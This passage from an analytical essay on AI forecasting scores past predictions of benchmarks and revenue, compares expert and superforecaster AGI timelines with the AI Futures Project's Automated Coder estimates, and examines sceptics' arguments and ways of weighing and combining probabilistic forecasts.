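|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
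| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, and were least accurate for Cybench. Some forecasters answered after OpenAI had announced o3, so they could take into account its large improvement on FrontierMath and its score of about 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the forecasters overestimated progress, and flaws in the benchmark may explain why. Epoch doubted this explanation, but in a February 2026 audit OpenAI found that at least 59 percent of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly have scored above 84 percent.

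The forecasters were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that used an outdated number for OpenAI, from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion annually. Many forecasters who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple. From the correct starting point, that would still have given at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even those who expected machines to surpass human workers within five years underestimated this growth.

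OpenAI rates the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or similar weapons. The forecasters also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from medium to high, and it did. Epoch counts the forecast as an underestimate, but as with Fermi's ten percent, a single outcome is weak evidence about the forecasters' judgement.

The AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very fast progress, reports some of its own staff's results in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended hand-picked cases in the debate with Aird, came 41st out of 413, and two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th. These are good results, but the group published results only for staff who agreed to be named, so they may not represent the rest.

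### Early results from the expert panel

Each month, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters, along with members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project. Few of the panel's questions have been settled so far.

One survey question used the 80 percent time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when a new survey round opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while the median superforecaster expected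 3.5 hours and the public 3. Reaching 3.4 hours would require the record to double about every seven months.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for the whole year and 18 minutes below the experts'. METR had tested the model before the survey opened, so the forecasters had started from an outdated figure here too. With a current one, they might well have forecast five or six hours. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covered an earlier round, had already concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

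The superforecasters no longer seem as sceptical as they were in 2022. They expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

Another forecast is harder to score because its summary is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel when AI systems would match superforecasters at predicting real events, and its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they probably have. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" is the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers and that the full report differs greatly from the institute's summary. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but anyone who grades the forecast should use the full report.

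The wording of the panel's questions can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that experts saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but later corrected this, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario was the closest match. An expert could give that answer either because they are sure progress will be moderate but expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, or because they see a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid.

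### Are the underestimates general?

Forecasters were much too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which is evidence against a general failure of nerve about technology. The 2022 results therefore do not support a rule that people should always expect technology to arrive sooner than forecasters say.

Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue as well as benchmark results. They have also overestimated progress on some tasks that are as easy to score as any benchmark, such as playing Angry Birds and learning Atari games in twenty minutes. Most of the underestimates involve language models, either what the models can do or how much customers will pay for them. Levermore likewise found that text and coding had progressed faster than the 2016 experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

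Many of these forecasts may have been wrong for the same reason. Researchers in 2022 did not expect language models to improve so quickly, so they underestimated progress in school essays, mathematics and code. If so, the many misses are weaker evidence than they seem that forecasters will underestimate the next development in AI, especially if it depends on robots.

AI questions in general may also be hard to forecast. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions, reviewed its settled questions about AI and found a Brier score of 0.207 on those with a yes-or-no answer. Critics called that close to chance, while Metaculus replied that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple formula by less on the AI questions than on the whole set, but Metaculus may just have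 asked harder questions about AI than about other topics.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate than those from 2022, but this does not prove that experts have learned from their mistakes. The 2025 forecasters were readers of an AI newsletter who already expected fast progress, and nobody knows what they would have predicted in 2022.

### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so participants' short-term accuracy gives no reason to favor either the long-term forecasts of those who saw high risk or those of participants who saw low risk.

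This is a weak test of whether forecasting skill lasts, because nobody knows yet which long-term views are right. Most participants were skilled, and 38 questions are too few to separate people of similar ability. The long-term questions were about catastrophes, so the answers do not show whether accurate forecasters expect AGI sooner.

In the AI Digest survey, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI Futures Project points out that the median forecaster was right about benchmarks and expected HLMI in 2030, which "would naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for that date. But the forecasters who expected HLMI later could make the same argument for their own dates.

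Much of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive is about what benchmark scores mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who thinks it will take several decades. They could agree on every benchmark score for the next two years and still disagree about AGI, because Erdil gives such scores less weight as evidence of how close it is. Checking short-term forecasts of the scores will therefore not show which of them is right.

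A question from the 2022 tournament shows how little the settled forecasts can do for the long-term ones. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters said 1 percent and the experts 9. Someone who trusted both groups equally would have said 5. Suppose that person now gives the experts more weight because they did better on the olympiad, in proportion to the chances the two groups gave it (8.6 to 2.3). The experts' share rises to 79 percent, and the combined forecast to

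0.79 × 9 + 0.21 × 1 ≈ 7.3 percent.

Even trusting the experts completely would raise it only to 9. A higher number requires assuming that they underestimated AGI as they did the olympiad, and that assumption cannot be checked against any of the settled questions.

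## Applying the historical cases to AI timelines

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published on AI when they expected AGI. Four thought nobody could ever build it and 23 thought it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small and may not be representative. Still, AI researchers today are much more divided than the physicists of 1933, most of whom seem to have agreed with Rutherford.

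### Who expects AGI, and when

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

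The 2050 date therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50) and a 60 percent chance by 2065 (0.8 × 75), so the chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project gives much earlier dates, but for a different event, the arrival of an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

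His simplest calculation appears in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. He assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. The time it takes to rise from today's *u*₀ to the level *U* of an Automated Coder is then

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) ÷ (*u*₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo puts today's speed-up at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months, which gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. He thinks today's speed-up could be as low as 1.04, which would mean AI hardly helps at all, but the formula would still give less than four years. The result depends far more on the assumption of steady doubling, for which there is little evidence. That evidence comes largely from seven months of surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, whereas Russell and Norvig based their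 chess forecast on thirty years of ratings.

Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. He lowered both figures from those the group's full model produced, because its results seemed too confident. All these forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it.

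Some forecasters moved their predictions even earlier after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi writes that the AI Futures Project now expects AI to fully automate AI research in 2027, though he puts the chance at somewhat under 50 percent. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

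| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Even odds by mid-2028 |
| Halstead, 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

A company could have an Automated Coder in 2028 and still be decades away from a system that outperforms the best lawyers, accountants and managers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the later steps to follow quickly, because AI would then speed up AI research. The panel's experts evidently give this speedup less weight, though the two groups may also disagree about when the Automated Coder will arrive.

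### What the sceptics doubt

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. In his view, a system must learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, before it can plan as people and animals do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks become unreliable when a problem differs from their training examples. He wants researchers to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Neither man says AGI is impossible, and both have proposed other ways to build it.

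Many academic researchers share some of these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Press reports changed the wording of the result. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* limited it to language models. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* described it as being about adding computing power and data to current models. A researcher could doubt that more data will be enough and still expect current approaches to succeed with some improvements.

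The number of people behind the 76 percent is also unclear. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31 percent chose the one on robots and other AI with a physical body, according to AAAI (2025). If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent would be about 112 people out of 147.

Two thirds of the respondents came from academia, according to The Decoder, and the AAAI report gives one reason why academics might be too cautious about the future. After several AI winters, researchers learned to avoid speculation and left it to philosophers. The report adds that even five years earlier, most of them would have laughed at guiding an AI system's behaviour with plain-English instructions. But according to its chapter on AI with a physical body, there is no intrinsic obstacle to human-level performance.

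Claims that AGI is impossible are now rare. Most of the dispute is about dates and methods, which Clarke's first law does not cover.

### Where AI differs from the old cases

Carlson and Karikó struggled because nobody would fund their work. AI companies are spending enormous sums on the approach that most AAAI respondents doubt, so if it can produce AGI, the sceptics are unlikely to prevent it. This removes one of the main reasons to worry about wrongful rejections. The investment is also some evidence for the optimists, since investors have examined the technology and risked their own money, but it is weak evidence because they can make a fortune from AI that never becomes AGI.

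Money can also go to the wrong method. TechSpot quotes Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, criticising the vast investments in scaling as misplaced. Russell also tells the story of Rutherford's mistake as a warning. He can consistently believe that experts often underestimate what is possible and that companies are backing the wrong method. The planners of the Manhattan Project paid for several methods at once. If AI companies put nearly everything into one, their budgets are weaker evidence about whether the others would work.

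Many of the people who work most closely on AI are optimists. Sarma and colleagues note that leaders of the top AI laboratories are among those who expect AGI within one to four years. This resembles powered flight, where people who built gliders were hopeful and most of the doubters had never worked on the problem. It differs from nuclear energy, which Rutherford and Fermi doubted although they knew more about the nucleus than almost anyone. Rutherford's listeners should have distrusted him, but a general rule of distrusting leading experts would today apply to the heads of AI laboratories as well as to LeCun.

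Insiders at AI companies may know things that outsiders do not, since the companies keep some results secret. But they also chose to work on AI because they believed in it, and they profit when others believe in it too. Even so, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while most other groups had underestimated progress. Todd has long argued that AGI may come soon, so a sceptic might have scored the same forecasts differently.

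Another difference is that AGI has no agreed test. When the Wrights' aircraft flew, witnesses could see that it had left the ground. The Cybernews survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Researchers who read this definition and knew the same systems still disagreed about whether AGI existed.

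Forecasters have tried several ways to deal with disagreement over what counts as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's question depends on a majority vote, so its forecast of 2050 is partly a prediction of what the panelists will be willing to call AGI. Metaculus sets conditions that a judge can check, but they are easier to meet than most definitions of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes its dates earlier. Another group they cite scores AI on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence. It scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent, but people can still dispute whether a score of 100 percent would be AGI.

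Other forecasters set no test for their predictions. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that he did not define AGI, even though he grades his predictions every year. He had just scored the previous ten as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Without a definition, both Benaich and his critics could claim at the end of 2027 that they had been right.

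Kelvin had said that no aeroplane would ever be "practically successful", and the Wright brothers' 59-second flight did not settle whether he was wrong. But people could see aircraft fly farther every year. Progress toward AGI is harder to judge, because a system may already be superhuman at mathematics while it still fails at jobs that an office junior does well.

As with Columbus's voyage, the people who fund AI may find something valuable other than what they were looking for. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to expect this. On average they gave a 70 percent chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040 (35 percent for about as much, and 35 for more), but their median forecasts imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. A sceptic may be right that today's methods don't lead to AGI but wrong to advise against funding them, as Columbus's examiners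 perhaps were. The discovery could also be harmful. Sarma and colleagues warn that systems well short of AGI could pose serious risks in cybersecurity or biology, so a government that waits for AGI before taking precautions may act too late.

### Many routes or many steps?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology fails only if every approach to it fails. He distinguishes goals that people can reach by any of several methods from plans in which every step must work. A critic who finds a fatal flaw in one step has shown only that a particular plan will fail. For example, engineers who said that vacuum tubes could not shrink much further were right, but computers kept getting smaller because transistors replaced the tubes.

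If five independent routes to a goal each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

But the routes are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the same obstacle blocks all five, and that if it doesn't, each has an independent 40 percent chance of working. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46 percent. In the extreme case, conservation of energy blocks every design for a perpetual-motion machine, so trying more designs doesn't raise the chance that one will work.

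Gwern accepts that a law of physics can rule out a goal entirely, and that some technologies depend on a single difficult step that nobody knows how to avoid. His example of such a technology is a proposal to breed human embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. He contrasts it with building a genome from scratch, for which there are many competing techniques.

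Counting the possible routes to a technology is also little help in predicting when it will arrive. The many ways to build a flying machine made it likely that someone would eventually succeed, but that was just as true in Roger Bacon's day, centuries before anyone did.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, list ten things that must all happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates.

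| What must happen by 2043 | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
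| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. The paper's ten estimates are equivalent to giving every step about a 58 percent chance, which produces a result of about 0.4 percent. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the result would be 11 percent, and at 90 percent it would be 35 percent.

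Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the steps depend on one another and the forecaster ignores this. If two steps each have a 50 percent chance but always succeed or fail together, the chance of both is 50 percent, not 25. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, for instance by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's. To answer the objection about parallel routes, they described the steps in general terms, such as inventing "the algorithms" without saying which. They also cite Gwern's essay when they agree that high confidence is unwise, although an estimate of 0.4 percent is itself highly confident.

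Their lowest estimate, for running costs, depends heavily on how much computing AGI needs. They think the human brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and give an 80 percent chance that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the same question for Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. That is at least 100,000 times less than their figure for the brain, and falls below their 80 percent range. Their estimate may be the better one, but experts disagree too widely about this figure for it to be a good basis for ruling AGI out.

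Much of the apparent conflict between them and the AI Futures Project comes from the definitions. The project also forecasts a later milestone, AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. It doesn't require that AI to be cheap, to have robot bodies or to run on vast numbers of chips, and it assumes that nobody slows progress on purpose. Taking those five steps out of the table leaves

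0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 14 percent.

This is only rough, since each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and matching top experts may be harder than the first two steps imply. But it multiplies their figure by 36 without changing the remaining estimates. The two groups still disagree, though far less than comparing 0.4 percent with "more likely than not" suggests.

In lectures in 2023, LeCun multiplied probabilities in a similar way. He argued that if a language model has a chance *e* of making an error at each word, an answer of *n* words has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of being correct. With an error rate of 1 percent and 500 words, that is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The calculation is right if the errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. But later models could notice and correct their mistakes, and by 2026 they were completing software tasks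 that take people hours. LeCun's calculation, like Newcomb's law of size, described an obstacle that engineers could get around.

### What follows from the 76 percent

Most of the AAAI respondents doubted only one route, or one family of routes, to AGI. They did not say that AGI was impossible or would take a long time. Gwern's argument therefore applies directly. Someone who thinks scaling will fail may expect another method to work, as LeCun does.

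But a new method also has to pass through several steps. Someone has to think of it, show that it works and develop it into a finished system. Suppose a respondent gives scaling a 20 percent chance of producing AGI within fifteen years. She also sees a 50 percent chance that someone will discover a better method in that time, and a 50 percent chance that a discovery would come early enough to produce AGI before the fifteen years are up. The new method then has a 25 percent chance of success. If the two routes are independent, her overall forecast is

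1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40 percent.

She is among the 76 percent who think scaling is unlikely to work, yet she considers AGI twice as likely as success through scaling.

Some researchers combine these views. In the Cybernews survey, 54 of the 103 said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 68 said it already existed or would arrive within five years. Those answers total 122, so at least 19 people gave both. Some may have been inconsistent, but others presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

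The AAAI result will be difficult to score even if AGI arrives. Around the time of the survey, companies were starting to train models to work through problems in long chains of reasoning. If that leads to AGI, optimists will say that current approaches were enough, while respondents who doubted them can say that reasoning was the new idea the field needed. AGI arriving in 2030 would therefore not by itself make the 76 percent's doubt a wrongful rejection.

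### How people who expect AGI use history

Both sceptics and proponents of a technology get history wrong. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the AI debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree mainly about history and technological change rather than about technical facts.

They mainly argue against the belief that technology progresses exponentially by its nature and must continue to do so. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a more elaborate version. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that new ones take over and keep the overall curve rising. He traces this curve back to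 the Big Bang and extends it to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

Gwern also describes progress as a series of technologies that each level off and give way to the next, but he concludes only that showing one technology has reached its limit does not prove that progress will stop. Kurzweil needs the much stronger claim that a successor will always appear on schedule.

Fisher and Severini criticise sceptics for the same habit. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks most growth follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out. In 2005 he fitted one to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. Internet use is now around 92 percent. Choosing either an S-shaped curve or an exponential means assuming in advance whether growth has a limit.

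There is also economic evidence that progress may be slowing. One group of economists estimated that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so the same effort produces fewer useful ideas. This is a reason not to take exponential growth for granted, though it does not settle whether AI will speed research up again.

Fisher and Severini ask too much of people who expect AGI when they say that anyone who believes it is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil's argument and Kokotajlo's simple calculation do rely on exponential growth, but steady, unspectacular progress could also reach AGI by 2050 if the remaining distance is short enough. Fisher and Severini say they do not mean to discredit the idea that AGI may come, and that more modest versions of that idea are easier to defend.

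The argument from smooth curves is also hard to reconcile with the argument from Rutherford and Wilbur Wright. Experts should have seen nuclear energy coming if technology follows a curve that anyone can extend. But if breakthroughs surprise even the people who make them, we cannot use a curve to predict when the next one will arrive. A writer who uses the curve to predict AGI in 2029 and Rutherford's mistake to dismiss the sceptics needs to explain why that mistake does not also undermine the prediction.

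Fisher and Severini think that belief in AGI can help bring it about. Companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable will race to be first, and the race makes AGI more likely. Woolley missed this kind of competition when he said nobody would pay for space travel. The effect of belief on investment also means that large AI budgets result partly from optimistic forecasts, so they are not independent evidence that those forecasts are right.

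### What to do with less trust in experts

Suppose you have two forecasts of AGI by 2035 that use the same definition. Established experts say 20 percent, and a more optimistic group says 70. If you give the experts 80 percent of the weight and the optimists 20, your combined forecast is

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30 percent.

Then you read about Newcomb and Rutherford, decide you have trusted experts too much, and weight the two groups equally. Your forecast rises to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 70 = 45 percent.

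The historical cases are a reason to give the experts less weight, but not a reason to give the optimists more. If that group had said 5 percent instead of 70, the same loss of trust in the experts would have lowered your forecast from 17 percent to 12.5. Giving the optimists more weight requires separate evidence in their favor, such as a good record on similar questions or a convincing account of the steps that remain.

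If you have no other forecast to trust, distrusting experts should mostly make you less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 if AGI arrives this century, with half of the probability between 2039 and 2065. Someone who thinks they are overconfident might keep the median but widen that range to 2033 to 2080. If AGI arrives this century, it would then have a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2033 and the same chance of arriving after 2080. The larger chance of early arrival can be a good reason to prepare, but not to believe that AGI will come early.

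Forecasts also have to be about the same thing before they can be combined. The AI Futures Project's figures are conditional on nobody slowing progress down. Suppose a group gives AGI an 80 percent chance by 2035 on that condition. If you think there is a 25 percent chance of a deliberate slowdown, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of AGI by 2035 to 30 percent, the adjusted forecast is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30, or 67.5 percent.

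Planners do not need to choose between the forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and concludes that none is especially reliable, and that AGI before 2030 is within the range of their opinions. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend deciding in advance which events should trigger a change of plan, such as AI carrying out software projects that last several weeks.

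### Two claims from late 2026

The five questions asked of the historical cases can also be asked of current claims. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, recently raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia. This is his own view, since his date is far earlier than the expert panel's. He has usually defined "minimal AGI" as a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, which is a lower bar than outperforming the top tenth of professionals. His forecast is also unusually stable. He already centred it on 2028 in a 2011 blog post, so unlike the forecasters whom Armstrong and Sotala studied, he has not kept AGI twenty years away.

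The new estimate came during a run of scientific results obtained with AI. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis prepared with Claude. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. The original proof had more than 17 million lines in a language that lets a computer check each step. A week later, Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks, and the proof passed all the main ones. The institute that lists the hypothesis among its prize problems had not yet recognised the proof. In 2025 a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had given AI no more than about a 30 percent chance of solving one of those prize problems by 2040.

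If the proof stands, it is strong evidence about mathematics but weaker evidence about AGI, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a manager handled a difficult employee well. Legg also gives a 35 percent chance that AGI will not arrive by the start of 2028. If it does not, a forecaster who gave it a 20 percent chance of arriving by then will have assigned 80 percent to the actual outcome, which would favour that forecaster over Legg by only about 2.3 to 1.

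The technology writer Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks that AI completes four times out of five inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Naam is not an AI researcher, and he does not say that AGI is impossible or predict when it will come. He is very sure that the charts are wrong, but gives no probability.

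His reason is good. Benchmarks contain tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. But four months is a short time, and most of his evidence comes from OpenAI, with some from Google, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. The figures could also understate progress if employees gave the AI harder tasks as it improved. Naam notes that influential forecasts predict that in 2027 AI will independently complete tasks that would take a person years. OpenAI's records should show by the end of that year whether AI can do this.
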